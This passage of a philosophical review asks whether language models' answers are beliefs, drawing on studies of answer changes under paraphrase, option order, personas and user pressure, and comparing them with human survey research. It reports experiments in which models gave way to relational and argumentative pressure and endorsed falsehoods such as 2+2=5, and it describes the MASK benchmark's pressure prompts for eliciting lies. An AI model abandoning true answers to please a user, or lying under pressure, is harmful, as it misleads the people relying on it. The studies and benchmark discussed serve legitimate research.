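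Ku attributes the small models' changes to chance, since they gained about as many correct answers as they lost. Their answers also varied without any shuffling. When Ku asked each question five times, one small model gave five identical answers on only 35 per cent of questions and the other on 45 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-5. The test favours strong models, though. When a model gets nearly everything right, its answers have little room to change, and a switch from one wrong option to another isn't counted.

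The order of the options matters more when none is clearly right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reversed the options in deliberately ambiguous moral scenarios, which changed 14.3 per cent of a base model's verdicts. After training that rewarded the model for how it argued, the figure fell to 6.6 per cent. Putting four well-chosen worked examples in the prompt, without any training, lowered it to 2.1 per cent. But the training hardly changed how often the model sided with whoever was telling the story. When it was given the same conflict from each side, it did so in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 per cent before training.

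Sometimes the order of the options affects whether a model answers at all. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved the option "unknown" between three positions in a test of social bias. On 7.8 per cent of items, the model switched between choosing "unknown" and choosing a substantive answer. As with paraphrase, these changes barely affected the overall rate of "unknown", which was almost the same under any single order as on average over all three.

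Jensen and colleagues tested eight frontier models for position bias as they advised on imaginary nuclear crises. The models chose from five options in random order, so without position bias each position would have received about 20 per cent of the choices. The actual shares ranged from 16.5 to 22.7 per cent. On questions with two options, the most biased model, Llama 4 Maverick, chose the second 65 per cent of the time.

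A fixed list of options can also misrepresent the answer a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation responses and 39 per cent of the others. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Two experts compared 40 of these alternatives with the listed options, and for 28, at least one expert matched the alternative to the model's usual choice. In those cases the multiple-choice format had removed the model's qualifications without reversing its answer.

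Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found larger effects of format on moral verdicts. They varied where the instructions appeared and whether the model explained its verdict before or after giving it. Across these structured formats, the verdicts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. When they added a format that let the models reply freely, all three formats led to the same verdict in 35.7 per cent of cases. Some of that drop probably comes from the coding, because another model had to sort the free replies into the five categories. Two human annotators doing the same task agreed on only 66 per cent. The coding can't explain the disagreement between the structured formats, because there the models chose the category themselves.

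### Assigned personas

Researchers often ask a model to answer as somebody else. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave models profiles of survey respondents and had them predict each person's answers. Over ten runs with the same profiles, agreement between runs on two survey questions was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. A strong model can therefore give very stable answers within a persona. If its answers differ between personas, it is following the prompt, and the difference is little evidence of how stable its answers are when it has no persona.

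A persona that leaves the task unchanged makes a better test. One of Ku's prompts cast the model as a law-school test instructor with a perfect score and told it how to work through each question. GPT-5 got 98.6 per cent right with this prompt and 98.8 per cent with no persona, and none of the eight models showed a significant overall difference. The test can't separate the effect of the persona from that of the advice on method, and similar totals could again hide changes on individual questions. An expert persona also gives a model no reason to answer falsely, whereas a flat-earther persona would.

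Jensen and colleagues varied the country that the model was advising, which is closer to varying its role. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of responses for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Changing the country arguably changed the question itself, because countries have different doctrines. A quarter of the responses for China, for example, mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. These differences may reflect stereotypes or sound strategy, and Jensen and colleagues say that they can't determine which from their design.

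### Conversational pressure

Sokol and colleagues tested whether models have core beliefs, meaning commitments that a person would keep even when unable to answer an argument against them, because so much else depends on them. In the October 2026 version of their study, they chose five claims that a model should keep if it keeps any, and argued for the opposite of each: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. The first cohort was eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second was eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

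Each conversation began with the false claim, which the model rejected. The user then tried up to 20 strategies, one per turn, and the researchers ran every conversation five times from scratch at temperature 0. The strategies fell into four groups, none of which included evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. In epistemic challenges, the user told the model that it only repeats patterns from its training data and can't check them. In relational ones, the user appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust them over "anonymous texts". In the third group, the user argued that if the model had admitted it couldn't be certain of one thing, it should suspend judgement about the rest. In the last group, the user criticised the model's style of argument, for instance by accusing it of conceding a point and then changing the subject.

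Every model in the first cohort gave way under relational pressure alone, typically within three to eight turns. Some models in the second cohort resisted appeals to friendship, pointed out the manipulation and refused to continue on the user's terms. They gave way later, after philosophical arguments about their own lack of knowledge and then criticism of how they argued.

The scoring is strict in two respects. First, a model "capitulates" if it endorses the false claim *or* openly suspends judgement about the true one, though not if it admits some uncertainty while still affirming the truth. A model that says it can no longer take a position on the Moon landing is therefore counted with one that declares the landing fake, although only the second has reversed its answer. Second, one capitulation in five runs is enough. If a model gave way in one conversation out of five on average, and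 the runs were independent, a set of five would contain at least one capitulation 67 per cent of the time. Sokol and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred, but their result does show, as they say, that pressure *can* dislodge these claims.

Some details of the procedure are unclear. Sokol and colleagues say that the conversations ran for all 20 turns regardless of the replies, but also that they stopped the first time the model gave way. They also say both that every model faced the same sequence of challenges and that the challenges were adapted to what the model said. This ambiguity affects any comparison of how long different models held out, but not the basic finding that they gave way.

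The supplement to an earlier version of the study gives a more favourable picture of the newer models. Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 kept its position on all five claims through 65 turns, or 13 per claim, while the smaller GPT-5 mini gave in on all five. The later version used up to 20 turns per claim, so longer or harsher pressure may explain the difference between the two versions. Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution is false, but retracted this a little later, while the user was still pressing, and called its earlier agreement a mistake.

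The supplement also reports a small experiment in which the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" persona and subjected it to long philosophical argument and personal attacks about the Moon landing. It eventually replied that it had no justified degree of confidence in the landing and that, if it had to give a number, 50 per cent would stand for withholding judgement. Sokol and colleagues concluded that a persona can remove the model's resistance. But the experiment tested only one model on one claim, and in the later version GPT-5.2 gave way without the friendly persona. The persona may have made the model easier to persuade, or the user may have pushed for longer.

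Sokol and colleagues did not test any humans. They expect people would more often keep the claim while admitting they couldn't answer the argument, and they note that no model did this when it capitulated. This is weak evidence, since a model that did so wouldn't have counted as capitulating. People also sometimes say "fine, have it your way" to end a tiresome conversation. The researchers excluded replies that were openly hypothetical or accommodating, but they acknowledge that a model could be playing along without saying so.

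Milder social cues, like those in ordinary requests for advice, also affect models' answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added single sentences to the Reddit posts in their study. Adding that most people thought the poster had overreacted made the models more likely to blame the poster. Adding the poster's own claim to have done nothing wrong often had the same effect, so the models weren't simply agreeing with the poster. Other people's opinions are at least weak evidence about who was at fault, so these shifts are easier to defend than changing an answer about the shape of the Earth for the sake of a friendship.

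A model's answer can also change during a conversation when nobody is pressing it to change. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable, so that a model's skill couldn't affect the result. They checked whether its choice stayed the same as the text grew longer. Larger size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, though it also led to more logical errors.

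### Which models and topics are steadier?

More capable models are usually steadier, especially on questions with a checkable answer. Shuffled options and irrelevant medical reports now affect the best models in at most a few per cent of cases. Sensitivity to paraphrase has fallen too, but the evidence is less consistent. GPT-5 scored from 0.75 to 0.95 on the X-rays, depending on the experiment. Capability does not fully predict steadiness, however. In the nuclear scenarios, all five runs agreed on 72 per cent of escalation prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro but on only 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, although both are frontier models.

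Even a single model's consistency depends heavily on the topic. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, all five runs agreed on 99 per cent of prompts, because the models nearly always advised against it. When they asked how far to escalate a crisis, all five runs agreed on 43 per cent of prompts across all models, and on 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These results suggest that answers are stable where a model leans heavily one way. They don't separate the effect of option order from that of random sampling at a temperature of 1, because both varied between runs.

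Other results fit this explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that editing a post was more likely to change a model's verdict if the model had already given inconsistent verdicts on the unedited version, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 across models. In the questionnaires that Shao and colleagues used, rewording changed scores most for moral foundations, such as loyalty and purity. It had relatively little effect on scores for social dominance and sadistic impulses, which most models firmly rejected under any wording.

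*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that the order of scenarios and the wording of questions also shift people's moral judgements, and describes it as unsettled whether the effects are larger in models. Without data from people answering the same items, it is unclear whether a model that changes its verdict in 14 or 24 per cent of cases is less consistent than people are.

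The claims Sokol and colleagues tested are the exception to the link between topic and how much answers change. Models reject "2 + 2 = 5" about as firmly as they reject anything, yet sustained argument still got them to abandon that position. Models became more resistant between October 2025 and February 2026, but an answer that stays the same under paraphrase and shuffling may still change when a user keeps arguing.

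The studies have tested the newest models least. The newest models in the broad test of factual paraphrase are GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, and the Reddit study used models of the same age or older. The newest model tested on shuffled law-school questions is GPT-5, and the newest in the core-beliefs study is GPT-5.2. GPT 5.5 appears only in the online-safety study, which repeated identical prompts, and in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which includes a comparison of paraphrased moral scenarios. The evidence on personas is the most limited. None of these studies gives a current model a range of personas, keeps the factual question the same and counts how many individual answers change.

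## Why would changing answers show that an answer is not a belief?

People change their minds too, so a changed answer alone doesn't count against the view that a model's answers are beliefs. Critics need a further assumption about belief, and at least three are available, each leading to a separate argument: that nobody can believe a claim and its denial, that something must settle which of two conflicting answers is the belief, or that beliefs change for reasons. Suppose the goldfish model says yes to one wording and no to the other nearly every time, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

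### Contradiction

1. A model believes *p* if and only if it states *p* when asked.
2. The goldfish model states *p* under one wording and not-*p* under another.
3. So it believes *p* and it also believes not-*p*.
4. Nothing can believe both *p* and not-*p*.
5. So a model's beliefs are not simply what it states when asked.

The weak step is the claim that nothing can believe two contradictory answers. If Marley-Payne is right about Ben, who sets off for a bridge that he knows is closed, people hold conflicting beliefs when they fail to connect them. Believing *p* and believing not-*p* also differs from believing the single sentence "*p* and not-*p*", which most models reject. Contradictory beliefs are even easier to accept on the commitment view, which treats believing as a kind of commitment. Someone can promise the same evening to two friends, and each can complain if she doesn't turn up.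 On this view, contradictory beliefs are possible, though they are a fault in the believer.

A sharper version of the argument targets the view that a model believes *p* if, and only if, it states *p*. The model states *p* under the first wording but not under the second, so the view implies that it both believes *p* and doesn't. A model can have contradictory beliefs, but it can't both have a belief and lack it, so the view can't be true. Defenders can avoid this problem by counting a yes under any wording as enough for belief. But then they have to say that the model believes both claims, which doesn't help predict what it will say about goldfish tomorrow.

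### Arbitrariness

1. At most one of the two conflicting answers is the model's belief.
2. If one is and the other isn't, something must make the difference.
3. On the answer-as-belief view, stating a claim when asked is all it takes to believe it, and the model did this both times.
4. So nothing in the view makes one answer, rather than the other, the belief.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that the view needs an extra rule for picking out the answer that counts, not that the model has no belief about goldfish. Defenders might propose counting the answer to the plainest wording of the question, for instance. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give a reason to expect trouble with any such rule. A model can base its response on everything in the prompt and on everything missing from it, so no prompt, however clever or plain, gets outside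 the context to what the model "really thinks".

If a belief is something separate from the statement that expresses it, one of a model's conflicting answers may be its real belief even if nobody can tell which. In the same way, a historian may be unable to tell which of a king's two letters gives his true opinion, though one of them may do so. Someone who holds that believing consists in stating can't say this, because on that view there is no further fact about which answer is the real belief.

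### The wrong cause

1. A change of belief is a response to reasons.
2. The order of the options gives no reason to think that any of them is true.
3. The model's answer changed because the order changed.
4. So the change in the answer was not a change of belief, and the answer did not express one.

Philosophers who tie belief to evidence usually claim something weaker than the opening premise. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, argues that a belief must be *capable* of rational revision whenever the believer has strong enough evidence against it. Revision is rational, in Helton's sense, if it responds to evidence, goes in the direction the evidence supports and follows a normal route. Someone who believes that today is Wednesday and loses that belief when lightning strikes has not responded to evidence. Someone who reads that the government has captured an extraterrestrial, falls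 off a chair in shock and so loses the belief that extraterrestrials don't exist has changed because of evidence and in the right direction, but not by a normal route. Both people had a belief to lose, so a change that isn't rational in this sense doesn't prove that there was no belief.

Helton also allows that circumstances can mask the capacity, just as thick padding stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. The view explicitly covers machines, in which the capacity might be masked by quite different circumstances than in us. A language model can pass this test on some questions, as Kassner and colleagues' model did when it corrected its answer about swallows' gills after the prompt supplied a relevant fact. But Helton treats revisability as necessary and probably not sufficient for belief, so passing doesn't establish that the model believes its answer.

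Critics can repair the argument by asking what the answer depended on before it changed. Phi-3-mini kept choosing option A after "heat" had moved to another position, so its preference for the first option had also helped produce its original, correct answer about radiators. Unlike lightning, which interrupts a belief from outside, a first option is part of every multiple-choice question. The changed answer is therefore evidence that the original one rested partly on something irrelevant.

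The repaired argument is a serious problem for Hieronymi's and Singh's accounts. Hieronymi holds that a believer has settled whether *p*, and picking whatever comes first doesn't settle anything. Singh holds that a believer can't be indifferent to the evidence. The argument is a much smaller problem for Brandom's account, because if Nadia had said 23:40 only because it was the first time listed on the page, her friend could still hold her to it. The argument also has to be applied to each answer separately, so it has no bearing on nearly all of GPT-5's answers to Ku's law-school questions, since shuffling the options hardly affected them.

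### Could the belief have changed from moment to moment?

Defenders can avoid the first two arguments by saying that the model holds each belief only on the occasion when it is asked. The model then never believes both claims at once, and neither answer has to be its one real belief.

A belief can be short-lived. A man who mistakes a stranger across the street for his brother may be wrong for only a second, but he would wave during that second, and the mistake would explain the wave. The test is how much a belief would explain while it lasted. If the goldfish model says yes and then recommends a training schedule of several weeks for a goldfish, the belief explains the schedule. But if a belief begins with the word "yes" and has no effect afterwards, then "it said yes because it believed so" only repeats that it said yes.

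The pattern of answers also doesn't fit a change of mind. Suppose a user asks the first wording, then the second, then the first again, each in a fresh conversation, and gets yes, no, yes. Someone who changes her mind tends to keep the new view until something else changes it. Here the answer reverts as soon as the first wording returns, and it would do so whatever the order of the questions. The wording predicts every answer, and the supposed beliefs add nothing to the prediction. So this defence keeps the view that answers are beliefs consistent, but leaves out most of what people want from talk of beliefs.

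### Which changes count against the view?

Many changes in a model's answers are harmless, and some would be worrying if they *didn't* happen.

| What changes | Example | Does the new answer count against the view? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | "Heat" moves from first place to last | Yes, because position has no bearing on the truth |
| Wording, with the same meaning | Two versions of the goldfish question | Yes |
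| Evidence | The prompt now includes a study of goldfish memory | No, since a believer should respond to it |
| What the question means | "Is a tomato a fruit?" in a botany lesson, then in a kitchen | No, because the answers concern different claims |
| Whether the model is pretending | A request to speak as a flat-earther | No, since it isn't answering in earnest |
| Only the random draw | A model with a 52 per cent chance of saying yes | Not necessarily, since it may be undecided |

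Some of these cases are less clear than they look, because wording can carry information even when the literal question stays the same. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that economists have made this argument about people. In Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiments, people chose differently when the same facts were worded differently, but they may have been drawing conclusions from what the experimenters chose to mention. Similarly, "Does a goldfish's memory *stretch* to months?" may hint that the speaker doubts it. Anyone who defends a changed answer this way should be able to say what the wording suggested and why that supports the new answer, which can't be done when the only change was moving an option from first place to third.

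Pressure from a user may or may not include a reason to change an answer. For Helton, conflicting evidence includes both evidence for the opposite claim and evidence that undermines the grounds for a belief, such as news that one's eyesight is failing. The epistemic challenges in Sokol and colleagues' study offered reasons of the second kind, though they were poor reasons to change an answer about the capital of Spain. The study's appeals to friendship offered no reason to change an answer.

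A model that gives "yes" and "no" nearly even odds may have a stable attitude, that the question is open, even if its answers change. A flat "yes" still misrepresents that attitude, and a defender who equates belief with the stated answer has to say that the model believes yes.

### People's answers change too

Survey researchers have known for more than eighty years that people's answers depend on how they are asked. In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment on free speech in the United States. According to CBS News, 75 per cent of Americans would "not allow" speeches against democracy, but only 54 per cent would "forbid" them. *Lack of Replication or Generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2014 project that found the same effect in 36 repetitions across ten countries and seven languages.

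The two figures come from different groups of people, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least 21 per cent of people would refuse to allow such speeches under one wording and decline to forbid them under the other. The true share could be higher, because the experiment measures only the difference between the share who shift in that direction and the share who shift in the opposite one. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, found that opposite shifts can cancel. Answering questions on public spending first made most people less likely to object to their taxes, but made those most opposed to spending more likely to object.

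In the best-known experiment on question order, from 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported that 37 per cent of Americans would let communist reporters into the country. The figure was 73 per cent among people who had first said whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The 2014 project repeated this experiment too, usually with North Korea in Russia's place. Silber and colleagues report that the effect was statistically significant in only 36 per cent of the individual samples, though it was clear when the researchers pooled them.

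Here the earlier question gives people a reason to change their answer, even though the change looks like the goldfish model's. Once people have said that Russia should admit American reporters, they see that fairness requires their own country to admit Russian ones. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar result from 1947. Support for letting businesses contribute to political campaigns was 14 per cent when that question came first and 24 per cent when it followed one about labour unions. Support for letting unions contribute was 23 per cent when that question came first and 16 per cent when it came second. Smith adds that asking about Russian reporters first lowered support for sending Americans to the Soviet Union only among people who wanted to keep the Russians out. If order alone had changed people's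 answers, it should have changed the others' answers too. So the most famous human example may be one of the changes that don't count as evidence against belief.

Two experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser are harder to classify. In 1979, 60.7 per cent of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. Only 48.1 per cent said so when first asked about abortion in cases of a serious birth defect. People may have taken the later question to exclude birth defects, which would make it a different question, but Smith notes that support also fell among people who opposed abortion even for birth defects, and so had nothing to exclude. He suggests that everyone who hears the specific case first may infer that the general question involves no special circumstances. Stark and colleagues found the effect in most of the 12 countries they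 studied, and education made no difference to it.

Schuman and Presser's other experiment, from 1974, added only two words to a question. 65.8 per cent of people agreed that a speaker against religion should "be allowed to speak", while 71.7 per cent agreed when the wording was "be allowed the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues found this effect in five of 11 countries, all places where people particularly value freedom. The added words may remind people of a reason they already accept, even though they give no new information.

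Other effects can't be explained this way. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that 59.6 per cent of people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2 per cent disagreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. It seems that many people will agree with either statement. In another study, 30 per cent gave opinions on proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and offering "no opinion" as an option cut this to 10 per cent or less.

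Even answers about plain matters of fact can change with how the question is asked. In a telephone survey that Kalton and Schuman describe, interviewers asked whether the family's income was more than a given sum, then moved on to the next sum. When they started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5 per cent of people reported an income of $15,000 or more. When they started at $25,000 and worked down, 63.7 per cent did. It is much more plausible that these people had a rough idea of what their family earned and the procedure distorted their reports than that a quarter of them had no beliefs about it.

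### Non-attitudes and samples of considerations

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) examined Americans' answers in January and June 1980 to questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. Surveys that question the same people three or five times suggest that nearly all of these changes are random rather than real changes of opinion.

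The political scientist Philip Converse had offered a bleak explanation in 1964. Many people, he argued, have no meaningful beliefs about the issues that divide politicians, and when an interviewer asks, they politely choose an answer more or less at random. These are *non-attitudes*. On a typical issue in his data, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. In the simplest version of his model, a share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion and everybody else flips a coin, so

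$$\text{agreement} = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Agreement of 65 per cent then means that *s* is 30 per cent, and the other 70 per cent have no opinion to report.

Other researchers replied that nearly everyone has a stable "true attitude", which vague questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman reject both accounts. They think most people have a mixture of *considerations*, or reasons for favouring one side, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Recent events and earlier questions make some considerations easier to recall. One of their examples is a teacher who was interviewed twice and showed no sign of doubt either time. In May the teacher emphatically wanted more public spending because schools were in crisis, but in June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

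Suppose that 80 per cent of someone's considerations favour spending and that she answers from a single one, drawn at random. She will favour spending 80 per cent of the time, and two of her answers will match with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

If she draws five and goes with the majority, she favours spending about 94 per cent of the time, and two of her answers match about 89 per cent of the time. Extra thought should therefore make people's answers more stable. But when Zaller and Feldman had interviewers prompt people to think aloud before answering, answers did not become more stable from one month to the next, and those of less politically aware people seemed to become less stable. The two versions of the survey differed in how they offered "no interest" as an answer, which may have distorted that comparison.

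The two calculations give nearly the same figure for very different populations. Agreement of 65 to 68 per cent could mean that most people have no opinion, or that everybody leans clearly to one side. So how often answers change can't by itself show whether there is a belief behind them, in people or in models.

The comparison with people supports only part of the case for machine belief. If changing answers proved that there was no belief, most people would have no beliefs about public spending and many would have none about their own income, so changing answers are not enough to show that belief is absent. But none of the three explanations of the human data treats the answer as the belief. For Converse, many answers have no belief behind them. For his critics, the true attitude can differ from the answer. For Zaller and Feldman, an opinion has "both a central tendency and a variance",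 and one answer is a single draw from it. Defenders of machine belief who rely on this comparison therefore have to give up the claim that a speaker believes whatever they say when asked.

Commitment theorists may object that people hardly commit themselves when they answer just to humour a pollster. That's plausible, but it implies that answering a question isn't enough for commitment, so we would also need to check whether a chatbot's answers commit it to anything.

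### Where people and models differ

The comparison is loose. Most of the survey evidence is about policies, where a person can have good reasons on both sides. The goldfish question has a right answer, and so do the factual questions on which GPT-4.1's results changed with the wording. It is natural to have mixed considerations about public spending but odd to have them about who won a particular prize. Zaller and Feldman also expect people to be steadier on matters close to everyday life, and they accept that some people have entirely consistent views.

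Order effects in people and models also have different causes. Many human order effects depend on memory, since people adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one. A model in a fresh conversation has no earlier answer to fit, so its changes between conversations can't come from a wish to be fair or consistent. Rearranging the options, which is the purest test of irrelevant order, seems to affect people only a little. Kalton and Schuman report a shift of about 2 percentage points on four simple questions that interviewers read aloud. That is far less than the effect on small models, though the strongest models are now about as stable as people on questions with definite answers. The comparison is rough because none of these studies gave the same questions to both people and models.

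A person who hears both of her answers can usually see the conflict and try to resolve it, although experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, suggest that she may not notice. Researchers can ask a model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers, which they can't do with a person. This makes it much easier to tell a consistent tendency from random variation.

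People also do things besides answer questions. In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, someone who keeps investing in an American share index evidently expects it to rise, whether or not she says so. The families in the income survey pay rent and decide what they can afford, so nobody doubts that they have beliefs about money, even though their answers are muddled. A model acts only by producing text, so if we doubt that it believes one of its answers, most of the evidence we can check is more text.

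## Can one of the answers be singled out as the belief?

Defenders of the answer-as-belief view could respond to the charge of arbitrariness by giving a rule for which answer counts. There are at least five candidates: the answer to a plain question, the most frequent answer over many prompts, the answer after reasoning, the most confident answer, and the answer, if there is one, that stays the same however the question is reworded.

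An invented example shows how far these rules can disagree. Suppose we ask a model whether a goldfish can remember something for months. We ask in five ways, 20 times each, each time in a new conversation. The model says yes 12 times when we ask plainly, 9 times when we paraphrase the question, 7 times when we reverse the order of the options "yes" and "no", 16 times when we let it reason first, and 5 times when we tell it to answer as an aquarium expert. All its other answers are no.

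| Rule | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 12 of 20 say yes | Yes |
| Answer after reasoning | 16 of 20 say yes | Yes |
| Most lopsided condition, as a stand-in for confidence | 80% yes after reasoning, against 75% no from the expert | Yes |
| All answers pooled | 49 of 100 say yes | No |
| Majority of conditions | 2 of 5 favour yes | No |
| All answers pooled, without the persona | 44 of 80 say yes | Yes |
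| Same answer in every condition | The conditions disagree | No belief |

Some of these margins could be luck. A model equally likely to answer yes or no would say yes at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. But more samples might not help, because if these percentages are the model's true rates, the rules will still give different results after a million answers.

### Asking plainly

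The usual way to find out what somebody thinks is to ask them straightforwardly. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, build a definition of credence, or strength of belief, on this idea. They take the prompt "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that amounts to yes, including "yeah" and "indeed". Call this total $a(p)$, and the total for replies that amount to no $d(p)$. The model's credence in *p* is then

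$$cr(p) = \frac{a(p)}{a(p) + d(p)}$$

If the yes replies have a total probability of 45 per cent, the no replies 30 per cent, and replies such as "I can't discuss that" the remaining 25 per cent, the credence is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. Hofweber and colleagues restrict the definition to "revealed belief", since a model that had learned to lie could give answers it did not believe.

Any definition like this has to specify a prompt. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so a definition that uses one of them "arbitrarily privileges" it over the other. Defenders can reply that a plain question doesn't pressure the model or invite it to pretend. That is a good reason to prefer the plain question to a request for a flat-earther's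 opinion, but not to an equally plain paraphrase, which in the goldfish example gives the opposite verdict.

### Counting the answers

Pooling answers from many prompts avoids relying on any one prompt and reduces the effect of chance. A single sampled answer may not be the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, and this happened even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

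However, the sampling settings also affect the frequencies. If the goldfish model has a 60 per cent chance of replying "yes" to the plain question at a temperature of 1, and "no" is the only alternative, halving the temperature raises the chance to 69 per cent. At temperature 0 it always replies "yes". Some programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which makes answers look more consistent. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* suggests using the temperature from training, typically 1, and discarding no tokens. Even then, the paper finds no positive account of why the frequencies should match the model's credences.

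Choosing the prompts is harder. In the example, leaving out the persona changes the pooled verdict from no to yes. If we leave out the reasoning condition instead, 33 of 80 answers are yes, so the verdict is a clear no. If we count the plain question twice, 61 of 120 are yes, so the verdict is yes. Weighting every prompt equally isn't neutral either, because replacing our one paraphrase with ten would make paraphrases count for ten times as much. We could weight each wording by how often users ask it, but then the model's belief about goldfish could change because users had started to phrase their questions differently, even if the model stayed the same.

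We can't use the commitment view to choose the weights. When Nadia says that the last train leaves at 23:40, she is answerable for that claim, whatever she would have told nine other people who asked in different words. We can estimate how she would have answered them, but her commitment doesn't depend on that estimate.

### Reasoning first, or asking how sure the model is

An answer given after reasoning looks like a better candidate for a commitment than an immediate one, because the model has at least done something that resembles settling the question, which Hieronymi requires for a commitment. Whether reasoning makes a model's answers steadier is an empirical question.

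Still, the model may give different answers on the occasions the rule picks out. In the example, it reasons its way to no in four runs out of 20. Someone who says the model *believes* yes because the other 16 runs ended that way has gone back to counting answers. The rule also changes the question. If the model says no at once and yes after three paragraphs of reasoning, the yes may be a conclusion it has just reached, and so not tell us what it believed when it said no.

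The most confident answer is another candidate, since people usually stand by what they are sure of. Stated confidence can also be quite informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the best models, a single stated probability recovers over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of a latent belief inferred from many responses.

But stated confidence varies too. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measured how much models' reported probabilities changed when the prompt said that answers would be scored by mean squared error. Repeated reports under the standard prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.097, and reports under the two prompts differed by 0.123 on average (as a root mean square). That isn't strong evidence that the wording mattered, because two single reports with that much random variation would differ by about 0.14 anyway.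 The Llama model's difference of 0.218 is harder to explain by chance. Whether or not the wording matters, any rule that uses stated confidence to single out a belief must also specify which report to use.

Picking the most confident answer also favours whichever prompt produces the most overconfidence. A model playing a flat-earther might well report 99 per cent certainty. In the goldfish example, two fewer yeses from the aquarium expert would make that condition's answers the most one-sided and reverse the conclusion.

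### Answers that survive rewording

The strictest rule counts an answer as a belief only if it survives every rewording. Somebody who has settled a question should give the same answer however we ask it, and under this rule we never have to choose between conflicting answers. But the possible rewordings are endless, so the number of beliefs we find depends on how many we try. If a model has an independent 99 per cent chance of affirming *p* under each of 100 wordings, it will affirm *p* under all of them only 37 per cent of the time. Sokol and colleagues eventually got models to stop rejecting even "2 + 2 = 5".

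In practice, researchers stop after a few checks. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure lying, which they define as stating something contrary to what one believes in order to make somebody accept it. A typical example from their set of 1,500, of which 1,000 are public, combines a checkable claim, a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a motive to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same claim. They needed a workable way to identify a model's belief, so they defined it as the answer the model gives when it is not pressured to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

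Scale Labs' *MASK* page sets out the steps:

1. Ask the main question three separate times, for example "Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?"
2. If the three answers differ, record that the model lacks a belief.
3. If they agree, ask two related questions once each.
4. If either answer conflicts with the main one, again record no belief. Otherwise, the main answer is the belief.

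Ren and colleagues use the related questions only for yes-or-no claims, so the check for numerical claims consists of the three repetitions. A second language model identifies which value of the claim each reply supports, if any. It treats "some people say" as no clear answer. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final results agreed with the automated ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

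The goldfish model would usually fail this test. With a 60 per cent chance of yes on each independent answer, it gives three matching answers only 28 per cent of the time. It would go on to the related questions with a yes in 22 per cent of runs and with a no in 6 per cent. The procedure would therefore usually lead to the reasonable conclusion that the model has no belief, but it could occasionally lead to the conclusion that the model believes one of the answers.

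The procedure is a weaker test of prompt sensitivity. The three repetitions use the same question, so they can't detect changes between wordings like those Riasat found. The related questions do vary the wording, but they mainly check whether the model's claims are consistent with each other. None of the steps reverses a list of options or assigns a persona, so a model could pass them all and still change its answer under either condition.

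#### What happens to the inconsistent cases

Ren and colleagues count an answer as a lie only if it contradicts the model's recorded belief. If no belief is recorded, they group the answer with evasive replies. The headline honesty score is 100 per cent minus the percentage of lies, so it goes up when a model's beliefs are unclear, as Scale Labs acknowledges. Evasions and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses on the Scale Labs leaderboard.

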